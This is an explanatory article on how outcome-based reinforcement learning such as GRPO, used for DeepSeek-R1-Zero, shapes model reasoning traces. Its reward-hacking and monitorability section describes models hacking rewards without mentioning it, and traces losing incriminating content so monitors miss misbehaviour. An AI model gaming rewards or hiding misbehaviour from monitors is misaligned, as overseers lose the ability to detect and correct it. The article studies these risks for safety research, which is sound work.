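# How outcome-based reinforcement learning shapes the content of model reasoning traces

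## What outcome-based training rewards and what it leaves unscored

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its answer. For a mathematics problem, the trace may contain algebra, false starts and a check of the result. For a programming task, it may contain a plan and some guesses about why a test fails. Many developers train such models by outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the final result, and training makes the text of successful attempts more probable. The program does not score the trace, but training still changes it, because the same weights produce both the trace and the answer, and training adjusts the probability of every word in both.

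Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's training. First, in pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example texts written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own attempts, and each receives a numerical grade called the reward. A complete attempt, including both the trace and the answer, is called a rollout. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can grade the attempt by comparing its answer with a known one or by running its code against tests. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) call such a reward "outcome-based" because only the final answer determines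 it.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the plainest large example. The Chinese company DeepSeek described it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper that also introduced the more polished model of that name. The developers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning altogether, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore. The reward had two parts, added with equal weight:

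- An accuracy score for a correct result. For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with the known one; for competition programming, a compiler and a set of test cases did the job.
- A format score for putting the reasoning between one designated pair of tags.

The prompt asked the model to reason and then answer, but did not say how to reason. No term in the reward measured whether the reasoning was true, brief, or intelligible to a person. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Over that period, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

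### From one score to every token

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). "Policy" means the model, treated as a rule for choosing the next token. GRPO has four steps for each question.

1. The current model writes a group of $G$ rollouts to the same question $q$. R1-Zero used $G = 16$.
2. The grader gives each rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$.
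3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from $r_i$ and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it did than its siblings:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. Training shifts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that every token of rollout $i$ becomes more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Leaving aside some safeguards on step size, the update follows the direction

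$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

where $o_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of rollout $i$, $T_i$ is the rollout's length in tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives that token in its context.

$A_i$ has no token index and multiplies the whole inner sum, which covers both the trace and the answer. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) state as a theorem in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that when the only reward comes at the end, every position in a rollout receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a decisive step or to filler. GRPO can therefore distinguish good rollouts from bad ones, but it cannot identify which tokens made a rollout good or bad.

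GRPO is this coarse because, to save computation, it omits a network used by the older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). That network, usually about as large as the model being trained, estimates the expected reward from each point in the text onward. The supplement to the Nature version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives another reason to omit it, specific to long traces: a model that revises itself may later contradict what it wrote early on, so a partial trace is a poor guide to the final reward. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a finer-grained variant of GRPO with process supervision, in which a separate model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the scores from that point on. This variant beat outcome supervision in that paper's own comparison. DeepSeek still avoided learned graders for R1-Zero, whether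 they scored steps or outcomes, because in DeepSeek's experience models learned to exploit them during large-scale training.

Variants of the formula are common. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. The original GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, which affects how long traces become. All of these versions apply one number to the whole rollout.

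### Eight rollouts

Suppose a model writes eight rollouts for one problem, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Four of the rollouts contain a checking step, such as substituting the result back into the equation, and three of those four end in the correct answer. Of the four without a check, one is correct. The mean reward is 0.5, and subtracting it gives each correct rollout an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation as well would double these figures. If all eight rollouts use the tags correctly, the format score raises each reward and the mean by the same amount, so the advantages don't change.

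| | Correct (+0.5 each) | Wrong (−0.5 each) | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a checking step | 3 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Without a checking step | 1 | 3 | −0.25 |

The update therefore makes checking more probable, on balance, although no rule anywhere names it.

Suppose the four checking traces also each contain the phrase "okay, here we go". The phrase doesn't help solve the problem, but its average advantage is also +0.25, so this update makes it more probable in the same way.

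Training on many rollouts removes part of the credit that useless phrases receive. If a phrase has no influence on the words that follow it, then among rollouts that are identical up to that point, those with the phrase succeed about as often as those without it, and over many groups the updates to its probability cancel out. Two kinds of useless phrase can persist anyway. The first tends to lead into something useful. If "okay, here we go" tends to come before a check, it raises the chance of a check and gets credit for it, even though the check would have worked as well without it. The second tends to follow a useful step and becomes more common as that step does. An accuracy score doesn't penalize unnecessary words, so it creates no pressure to remove either kind.

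A trace that omits the real basis of a correct answer earns +0.5, the same as one that states it. This matters more for the rest of the subject than the filler phrases do, because it means that training rewards candour only when writing the reasoning down helps the model get the answer right.

Yu and colleagues measured how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace, using 40 puzzle-like tasks and mainly Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. They cut each trace off after successive tokens, forced the model to answer at once, and compared the probability of its eventual answer with the probability after the full trace. If truncation makes no difference, the answer was in effect fixed before the model began to write. Accuracy rose with training, but on 19 of the 40 tasks the answer came to depend less on the trace, and on 17 a separate model became less able to recover the answer from the trace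 alone. For tasks where the trace ended up mattering little, training the model to answer directly, with no trace, gave similar gains in accuracy. Dependence on the trace and recoverability of the answer both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The models were small and could already partly do the tasks, so the results may well differ on hard olympiad problems, but they show that a rising score is not evidence that the answer depends on the trace.

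Outcome-based scoring gives no training signal on some problems. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of $1 - k/G$ and each wrong one $-k/G$, before division by the standard deviation. When all succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero. As Mishra and colleagues point out, the algorithm learns only from questions that the model sometimes gets right, and the traces the model writes for mastered questions do not affect the update.

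### The KL penalty

One further term in the usual objective does bear on the wording of a trace. The KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) charges the model for departing from the token probabilities of a reference model. The objective in *DeepSeek-R1* is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

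Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1 in a single update. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If the reference model produces ordinary prose, a large $\beta$ keeps traces close to it.

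R1-Zero was trained with only a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty's coefficient $\beta$ was 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. Such a penalty slows movement away from the base model but doesn't tie the trace to it. Other developers drop the penalty entirely, for a reason Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The penalty is usually meant to keep a model near the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, but a rule that checks answers is equally accurate on any text. This argument is sound for the accuracy of the reward, but it leaves out the readability of the trace, which the penalty had protected as a side effect.

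### Reward hacking, monitors and monitorability

A checkable reward can still measure the wrong thing. Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports a case in which DeepSeek trained a model against a learned grader of helpfulness, and the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. Yan and Hewitt built cases on purpose. In one, a program earns the reward only if it passes at least one test and fails at least one, although the instructions ask for a correct solution. They count an output as a hack when the flawed reward exceeds the reward a proper test would have given. The hacking is unverbalised if the trace does not mention the exploit.

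To catch such behaviour, developers use a monitor, a second model that reads traces or outputs and flags misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from the trace what the model is doing or will do. It is a less demanding standard than faithfulness, which requires the trace to reflect the computation that produced the answer. A trace may leave out most of that computation and still give a monitor enough information to detect misbehaviour.

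*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the trace lacks the information, the trace contains it in a form that is hard to understand, or the information is clear but the monitor still gets it wrong. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two properties of the trace itself, legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning that the answer needs). Language drift, a trace's movement away from ordinary human language, reduces legibility. A hack that the trace doesn't mention is a failure of coverage, though the surrounding text may be clear.

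Obfuscation is a change in the trace that makes misbehaviour harder to detect while the misbehaviour continues. The definition does not require the model to represent any aim of hiding the misbehaviour, so it includes cases where training happens to favour traces that omit the incriminating sentence.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect a trace to be informative even though nothing scores it. The first is necessity. A transformer, the standard architecture, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and the results of the late layers can re-enter the early ones only through tokens the model has written, so a long enough sequence of dependent steps has to go through the text. The second is propensity. Pretraining on human writing leaves models inclined to write out their reasoning in ordinary language even when they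 don't need to. Necessity is the stronger reason, but it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears, not that people can read it or that the incriminating part is included. Propensity is weaker because further training can change it.

### Three kinds of pressure on a trace

How further training affects that habit depends on which text is scored. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between training on the task score alone, indirect pressure on the trace through the output, and direct supervision of the trace.

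When the task score is the only reward, training puts no pressure on the trace except to lead to a correct result. R1-Zero's training comes close to this. The small exception is its format score, which concerns only the tags. Under such training, a trace may contain things that developers would penalise in an answer, such as an open statement of intent to cheat, because the reward does not penalise them in the trace.

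An output penalty punishes something in the answer or the actions, such as rudeness or a visible exploit, but leaves the trace unscored. A preference model that scores final answers on how good they look to people exerts similar pressure. Both can still change the trace, because the same weights produce the trace and the answer, and a tendency that training suppresses in one may weaken in the other. A change in the trace that results from a reward or penalty on the output alone is called spillover.

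A trace penalty applies to the reasoning text. Developers may want traces to be shorter, keep to valid steps, follow a certain style or contain nothing offensive. Some also penalise traces that a monitor flags. Training with such a penalty directly rewards traces that look acceptable, and a model can score well either by behaving better or by no longer writing down what it does.

Actual training runs often mix these pressures, and DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, was subject to all of them. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's helpfulness reward depended only on the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, while its harmlessness reward covered the entire response, including the reasoning. A further reward favoured traces in a single language. A finding about R1's traces may therefore not reflect outcome-based training alone, and R1-Zero provides better evidence of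 that training's effects.

Training can also put indirect pressure on traces that are not scored. Korbak and colleagues note that if human raters can see the traces, their reactions may influence the preferences used to train a reward model, even if that model never takes a trace as input. They also describe a slower route, in which developers read traces to find exploitable tasks, fix those tasks and train again. Over successive runs, this selects for exploits that the traces did not reveal.

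## Three views of what decides the content of a trace

Outcome-based training changes the reasoning trace without scoring it, and researchers disagree about what determines the trace's content. On the reward view, training makes whatever accompanies success more common and leaves everything else free to change. On the pretraining view, the base model already has the habits, and the reward mostly selects among them. On the developer view, the content follows from people's choices about example traces, prompt templates, extra reward terms, and which text a grader may see. Few researchers hold only one of these views, and some of the papers below support more than one. The views still differ on what should happen when someone changes the reward, the base model or the examples and keeps the rest fixed.

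### The reward decides

DeepSeek's papers on R1-Zero make the strongest claim for the reward. Nobody showed the model how to reason, yet its traces came to include checks, returns to earlier steps and alternative approaches. DeepSeek argues that a model will develop these behaviours unaided if correct answers to hard problems earn reward. The eight-rollout example above shows how this could happen for checking.

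The same reasoning implies that outcome-based rewards do nothing to keep a trace readable. Korbak and colleagues compare a trace to a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an output. Training shapes both only through their contribution to a highly rewarded answer. Before reasoning models, language models were trained almost entirely on data that people had written or judged. Outcome-based training doesn't rely on such data, and they worry most about what will happen as developers use much more compute for it. They point to earlier experiments in which models fine-tuned on outcome rewards drifted away from legible English. In the worst case they imagine, a model would use familiar words with completely different meanings, and most attempts at monitoring would fail.

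Their cautious wording (outcome reward "might no longer incentivise legibility") is appropriate, because a reward can fail to favour legibility without opposing it. Readable prose can persist if it doesn't lower the reward. A trace departs from ordinary language only when a shorthand produces better answers, a phrase gets credit for what follows it, or no penalty corrects random variation. The reward view therefore supports confident predictions only about features that affect the score.

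A mathematical argument for the reward's power comes from Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They begin with two rollouts, $i$ and $j$, written for the same question $Q$. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ on rollout $j$, which has advantage $A_j$, the log-probability of rollout $i$ changes by about

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid Q) \approx \eta\, A_j\, K_{ij}, \qquad K_{ij} = U_i^{\top} U_j$$

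where $\tau_i$ is the text of rollout $i$ and $U_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid Q)$ is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that text more probable. When $K_{ij}$ is positive, rewarding one rollout also promotes the other. When it is negative, rewarding one suppresses the other. A strategy, in their definition, is a group of rollouts that promote each other and respond alike to updates on the rest. The definition ignores meaning, but it lines up fairly well with what a person would call a method. Among correct solutions that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to a set of mathematics problems, pairs that used the same method had much larger positive $K_{ij}$ than pairs that used different ones.

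Huang and colleagues' main theorem covers GRPO and two related algorithms. It shows that, under certain assumptions about the learning rate and the length of rollouts, training will with high probability put nearly all of the model's probability for a question on a single strategy. Another theorem shows that even with a fixed KL penalty, the best strategy takes over if its lead in reward is large enough compared with the penalty's coefficient. Huang and colleagues use the result to explain abrupt drops in accuracy late in training, which they saw in two model families under five training recipes. They argue that solving varied problems requires a minimum number of usable strategies, and that training eventually destroys too many.

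That last step looks too strong as an account of large runs in general. R1-Zero's accuracy rose across 10,400 updates, although the theory allows for occasional runs that escape collapse. The narrower result is more useful here. If a model has two ways of reasoning about a question and one scores better, outcome reward tends to eliminate the lower-scoring one, however readable it is.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* tries to make such claims measurable. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research published it on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Most argument about such changes is still qualitative. One researcher might think that traces mention the grader more often because those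 rollouts score better, and another that the mentions merely accompany some useful habit. Measuring each pressure would let them test these explanations. Apollo Research reports that it verified the framework empirically across reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. The framework is meant to help developers find which pressure makes a misaligned trait spread, so that they can address the cause.

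### The pretrained model decides

A reward acts only on text that the model writes. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, a theoretical essay, argues that exploration therefore determines which motivations, as well as which behaviours, the reward function evaluates. It defines motivations as high-level internal features that mediate a model's behaviour, and makes no claim about felt desires. Two rollouts can reach the same correct answer from different motivations, and an outcome reward scores them equally. The motivation the model already favoured will then receive most of the reinforcement.

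The size of the run determines how strict this limit is. Over R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, a habit that appeared in one in 10,000 would have turned up about 530 times even if training had done nothing to promote it, while one that appeared in one in a billion would probably never have turned up. Pretraining therefore rules out habits that are practically absent, but only puts rare ones at a disadvantage.

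In 2025, Yue and colleagues made an influential case for the pretraining view, reporting that reinforcement learning on checkable problems sharpens abilities the base model already has. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and overtook them. This suggests that training made good solutions more likely on the first attempt but did not enable the models to solve many problems that the base models could not.

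Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, distinguish two meanings of "sharpening": strategy selection, which is learning which existing way of reasoning to use on which problem, and strategy improvement, which is getting better at carrying one out. To tell the two apart, they needed a task where they controlled every strategy the model had. They made up a version of arithmetic modulo 11 that replaces the numbers with arbitrary symbols, so that the model could not fall back on its ordinary arithmetic.

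In evaluation problems, the model applies a list of operations to a starting number. In inversion problems, it gets the result and has to find the starting number. The model can solve either kind by reasoning forward or backward. Suppose that, modulo 11, adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number $x$ gives 3. In a backward trace, the model undoes the steps, computing 3 − 1 = 2 and then 2 − 3 = −1, which is equivalent to 10. In a forward trace, it writes $x + 3$, then $x + 4$, sets this equal to 3 and solves for $x$. Forward reasoning is the natural choice for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion.

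Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 2,048 worked examples of two to five steps, using only forward traces, only backward traces, or a random mixture. They then ran GRPO on problems of six to nine steps, rewarding only the final answer.

| Traces in the worked examples | Accuracy on 2–5 steps, before GRPO | Accuracy on 6–9 steps, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
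| Forward only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Random mixture | about 80% | 95% or more |

Before reinforcement learning, the three kinds of model performed similarly overall. Those with a single strategy were nearly perfect on the problems that suited it and poor on the others. The mixed model could use both strategies but picked between them at random, so it often used the wrong one. Outcome reward trained it to match the strategy to the problem. It could not do this for the models with only one strategy, and their accuracy on the unsuited problems barely changed.

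A second experiment varied the share of evaluation problems in the reinforcement-learning set. When they made up 50%, 75% or 90% of the set, the share of forward traces rose to about the same figure, and accuracy was near-perfect each time. The reward favoured the method that suited each problem, although a count of forward traces alone could make it seem to favour forward reasoning as such. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that the growth of backtracking in DeepSeek's models may have a similar cause.

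Improvement also occurred but contributed less. Among traces that used the right strategy, the share with a wrong answer fell during training. This improvement required training on problems harder than those in the worked examples; training on problems of similar difficulty did not help the models generalise. No new strategy emerged during training.

That last finding is weaker than it sounds because the task offered little to discover, the model was small, and each run had at most about 256,000 rollouts, a twentieth as many as R1-Zero's. The experiment does show that outcome reward can leave a model stuck with a poor strategy when a much better one exists that the model doesn't already have. It is weaker evidence about pretraining than the paper's wording implies, because the two strategies came from fine-tuning examples that the researchers wrote.

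### Developers decide

The developer view starts from the point that, if the reward selects from a repertoire, whoever writes the examples strongly influences what it can select. R1-Zero is unusual because DeepSeek added very little between pretraining and reward, where most developers add a great deal.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current example. Beam is an open-weight model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which it uses 23.4 billion for any one token. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, chosen partly to preserve high-value science, mathematics and code. The model then went through two stages of midtraining, which is continued training on more specialised material. This material was built on data whose correctness could be verified, and it covered competitive programming, software engineering and the use of a computer through typed commands.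 Large-scale reinforcement learning began after a further round of supervised fine-tuning and covered many of the same areas. A habit that appears early in that run may therefore have come from an earlier stage, and it would be a mistake to credit it to the reward without checking.

Later training shaped the traces further. Reflection used on-policy distillation to merge separately trained expert models into one. In this method, a model writes its own text and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token, so the training signal, unlike an outcome reward, depends on the wording. Beam also had separate alignment and safety training.

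But the scale of reinforcement learning in the Beam report favours the reward view. The campaign generated more than 100 million rollouts over four weeks, about 19 times as many as R1-Zero's, and capabilities kept improving with no sign of a plateau. That much optimisation could erode habits learned in the earlier stages. We can't tell from the rising capability scores whether it did, because they don't measure what the traces contain.

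The research group Geodesic treats this as the central question about a model's starting point. Its *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses "pre-RL alignment checkpoint" to mean the alignment-relevant properties that pretraining, midtraining and early fine-tuning give a model before heavy reinforcement learning begins. The toy model illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training further strengthens a disposition that starts out ahead. If real training runs behave this way, a modest effort before reinforcement learning could matter more than a larger one later.

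Developers can also change which ways of reasoning survive reinforcement learning while keeping the same kind of final-answer check. Huang and colleagues tried this as a remedy for the narrowing they had found. For each question, a separate "coach" model wrote short descriptions of different solution methods, without any calculations or answers. Each group of rollouts received one description, and an added term in the objective kept any one method from dominating. Accuracy was up to 13.4 percentage points higher than that of strong baselines.

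Some choices concern the trace more directly. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers measure monitorability during training and consider going back to an earlier version of the model if it falls. They warn that a penalty on length might make a model skip important steps. They also decline to recommend that companies show traces to users. Public traces would let outsiders report problems, but they would also expose the company to embarrassment and legal risk, which would create pressure to train the traces to look safe. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that developers can improve monitorability by training for it explicitly.

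### A growth rule

The three views are easier to compare with a formula. Suppose a model has several competing habits for one kind of problem, and give each habit $b$ an adjustable log-weight $z_b$. The model uses the habit with frequency

$$p_b = \frac{e^{z_b}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}$$

If rollouts with habit $b$ earn an average reward $R_b$, the average over all rollouts is $\bar R = \sum_b p_b R_b$. Training moves each log-weight in the direction that raises $\bar R$. Differentiating gives

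$$\frac{\partial \bar R}{\partial z_b} = p_b\,(R_b - \bar R) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta z_b = \eta\, p_b\, \bar A_b$$

where $\bar A_b = R_b - \bar R$ is the habit's mean advantage. In words, the change in a habit's log-weight is proportional to how often the habit occurs, times how much better than average its rollouts do. Frequency comes in because a habit affects the update only through the rollouts that contain it.

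In the eight-rollout example, checking appeared in half of the rollouts and had a mean advantage of 0.25, so its growth term is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. A better habit that appeared in 2% of rollouts with a mean advantage of 0.5 would have a growth term of only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Both log-weights would rise, but checking's would rise 12.5 times as fast, so the better habit's weight would fall relative to checking's.

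The reward view is about $\bar A_b$ and the pretraining view is about $p_b$ at the start of training. The rule multiplies them, so neither is enough alone. A habit gets no push if it has no advantage or never occurs. The developer view is that people can set both numbers, using examples and templates for the frequency and the reward for the advantage.

The outcome depends on how long training runs. Suppose only two habits compete, with a fixed gap in reward, and the better one starts out rare. Solving the rule for this case shows that a better habit that starts at 2% needs about five times as many updates to reach 90% as one that starts at 50%. If it starts at 0.1%, it needs about 77 times as many. The better habit still wins eventually, so reward dominates the outcome of a long enough run, though starting frequency can dominate a short one. The two views may disagree partly because each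 side has runs of different lengths in mind.

A KL penalty limits how far this process goes, though often by less than one might expect. If the penalty applied only to the shares of the habits, the best trade-off between reward and penalty would give each habit a share proportional to

$$p_b^{\text{ref}}\; e^{R_b/\beta}$$

where $p_b^{\text{ref}}$ is its frequency in the reference model and $\beta$ is the penalty's coefficient. For a habit at 2% to overtake one at 50%, its average reward has to be higher by $\beta \ln 25$. With the coefficient of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, that means a lead of about 0.13. With R1-Zero's 0.001, a lead of 0.003 would do.

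The rule simplifies real training in at least two ways. First, it gives each habit its own weight, whereas habits in a network share parameters. Rewarding one rollout can therefore promote a habit that appears only in others, if both depend on the same parameters. The $K_{ij}$ term of Huang and colleagues accounts for this effect. Second, the rule simplifies the optimiser. AdamW, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, scales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients, which may weaken the handicap on rare habits.

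Variety in the training tasks can also offset a low starting frequency. *Physics of RL* studies this in a toy model where reward-seeking reasoning, which is reasoning about what will earn reward, competes with behaviours that score well without it. Lowering the starting probability of reward-seeking makes it less likely to win, but enough extra task diversity makes up for this. Plotted against starting probability and task diversity on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line. The growth rule gives a simple version of the same trade-off. A specialised habit that works on only one of $N$ equally common tasks can gain from at most one rollout in $N$, while a general habit can gain from all of them. If the two have similar advantages, the general habit grows faster once $N$ exceeds the specialised habit's frequency on its own task divided by the general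 habit's frequency.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic experiment fits the rule both when a strategy starts out common and when it is nearly absent. In the mixed model, each strategy started at about 50%. On short evaluation problems, forward reasoning was right nearly every time and backward reasoning 55–60% of the time, which gives forward traces a mean advantage of about 0.2 and a growth term of about 0.1. The model shifted rapidly toward forward reasoning, as the rule predicts. In the models with only one strategy, the other had a frequency near zero and barely grew, which also fits the rule. Neither case tests the rule on habits that start at 1% or 5%, where it is most informative. A good test would vary the starting frequency across that range and keep the reward fixed.

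### What each view predicts

The views make different predictions about the four features of traces that have attracted the most study.

| | Reward view | Pretraining view | Developer view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checking | Grows wherever it raises the score, even from a very low starting rate | Grows only in models that already check their work; different base models diverge under the same reward | Follows the example traces, and the difference survives reinforcement learning |
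| Length | Grows while extra text improves the score or the update formula favours it | Grows as the model shifts to longer habits it already has, then levels off | Follows length penalties, token limits and the length of the examples |
| Language | Drifts further from ordinary prose as training continues | Stays near human text; odd passages resemble ones the base model already writes | Stays readable if developers reward one language or start from clean examples |
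| Candour about cheating | Lasts only where writing down the exploit helps carry it out | Stays near the model's earlier tendency to say what it is doing | Depends on which text developers grade and on whether they train for openness |

Self-checking is the best behavior for separating the effects of reward from those of pretraining, because researchers can count how often a base model does it before reinforcement learning begins. Finding self-checking in the base model would be consistent with the reward view, since reward needs only a few examples to reinforce, but it would count against the stronger claim that incentives alone are enough. The most informative test is to give the same training to two base models that check their work at different rates.

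Length is harder to interpret. A longer trace may contain useful work, or it may be a side effect of the algorithm, such as the division by length in the original GRPO. Both explanations belong to the reward view, but they lead to different predictions. If traces grow because the extra reasoning helps, cutting them should lower accuracy. Changing the formula should shorten traces with little loss of accuracy if the formula is what makes them grow.

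The reward and pretraining views differ on which way a trace's language moves as well as why. Korbak and colleagues worry about scale, so a readable trace from a short run is only weak evidence against their concern. Following one model through a long run with a weak KL penalty and no reward for readability would give better evidence. If a small language reward kept the trace's language stable without much loss of accuracy, that would support the developer view.

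Candour about cheating is the most important of the four for safety, and the reward view is least definite about it. On that view, whether traces keep describing an exploit depends on how much the description helps. A complicated exploit may require written planning, which would keep the trace informative, but a simple one, such as printing the expected answer, needs no planning. The reward view therefore predicts more silence about easy hacks than about difficult ones. The pretraining view predicts this gap only where the base model already had it. On the developer view, the difficulty of the exploit should matter less than whether anyone penalised the model for what it wrote.

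## Whether reward creates self-checking or finds it in the base model

DeepSeek's best-known claim about R1-Zero is that the model came to check its own work without anyone showing it how. The dispute over that claim is hard to follow because "checking" can mean several things. A trace may contain a word associated with checking, such as "wait". It may contain an actual check, such as substituting a solution back into the equation. The check may also change the model's answer. Each can occur without the next, but researchers have often counted words like "wait" and drawn conclusions about whether checking changes answers.

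### The "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* prints an excerpt from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem is to find, for $a > 1$, the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}} = x$$

The model squares twice and gets $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$. Some lines later it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation.

The problem illustrates why a reward for correct answers might favour checking. Squaring an equation can add false solutions. This quartic factors into $(x^2+x+1-a)(x^2-x-a)$ and has four real roots that add up to zero, but only $x = (\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$ solves the original equation. For $a = 3$, the roots are 1, −2 and roughly 2.30 and −1.30, and only 1 works. A model that summed the roots without substituting them back would answer 0 and receive no reward.

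The excerpt is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The algebra before the "aha" is correct as far as DeepSeek prints it. The model then announces a reconsideration and restarts with the same squaring step, but the excerpt stops before any answer, so readers can't tell whether the model fixed anything.

DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reflection, merged from the suggestions of three people: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The combined count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Accuracy rose most on the hardest problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5, it went from about 55% to 90% at level 5, while levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90–95% and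 stayed there.

Reflective language and accuracy grew together in this run, but the word counts are weak evidence about cause. "But" and "however" are ordinary conjunctions, and the traces were getting longer, so the count of almost any common word would have risen. The late surge in "wait" may also have another cause. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a rollout to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that accuracy and length both jumped then. Other projects saw reflection grow without a sudden onset. *SRPO* (2025) found a gradual increase, and *Logic-RL* (2025) found steady growth in reflective words, with some self-reflection visible by step 10.

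DeepSeek itself gives pretraining much of the credit. Its supplement explains that the base model's training data included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of written reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, this exposure lets the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning can then pick out the good ones.

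To rule out imitation of earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. After about 10,000 updates, the trained version scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. But the model could still have learned self-checking from textbooks and forums, where people check their own work. The scores also measure only accuracy, which can improve without more self-checking.

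### Reflection before any reward

Within weeks of R1-Zero's release, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for self-reflection in base models in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. They tested the Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, Rho-Math, DeepSeek-Math and Llama 3 families on 500 MATH problems. Each model answered every problem eight times at each of ten temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is), giving 40,000 responses per model. They searched these for phrases such as "recheck", "try again" and "let's think again", but left out "wait" because a model may write it without reconsidering anything.

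Every family except Llama produced some of these phrases before any further training. The Qwen2.5 models, which most public attempts to reproduce R1-Zero had started from, produced the most. The reflection attributed to reward in those attempts may therefore have already been present in the base models.

When Liu and colleagues read responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they found that a reflection could do one of four things:

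- confirm a correct answer
- correct a mistake
- introduce an error (in one response the model had correctly found $x = 12$ and then changed it to 4)
- repeat itself without producing a valid answer

They call the last two "superficial self-reflection". In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflective phrases occurred in responses that ended in a wrong answer, and they concluded that base models are prone to superficial reflection.

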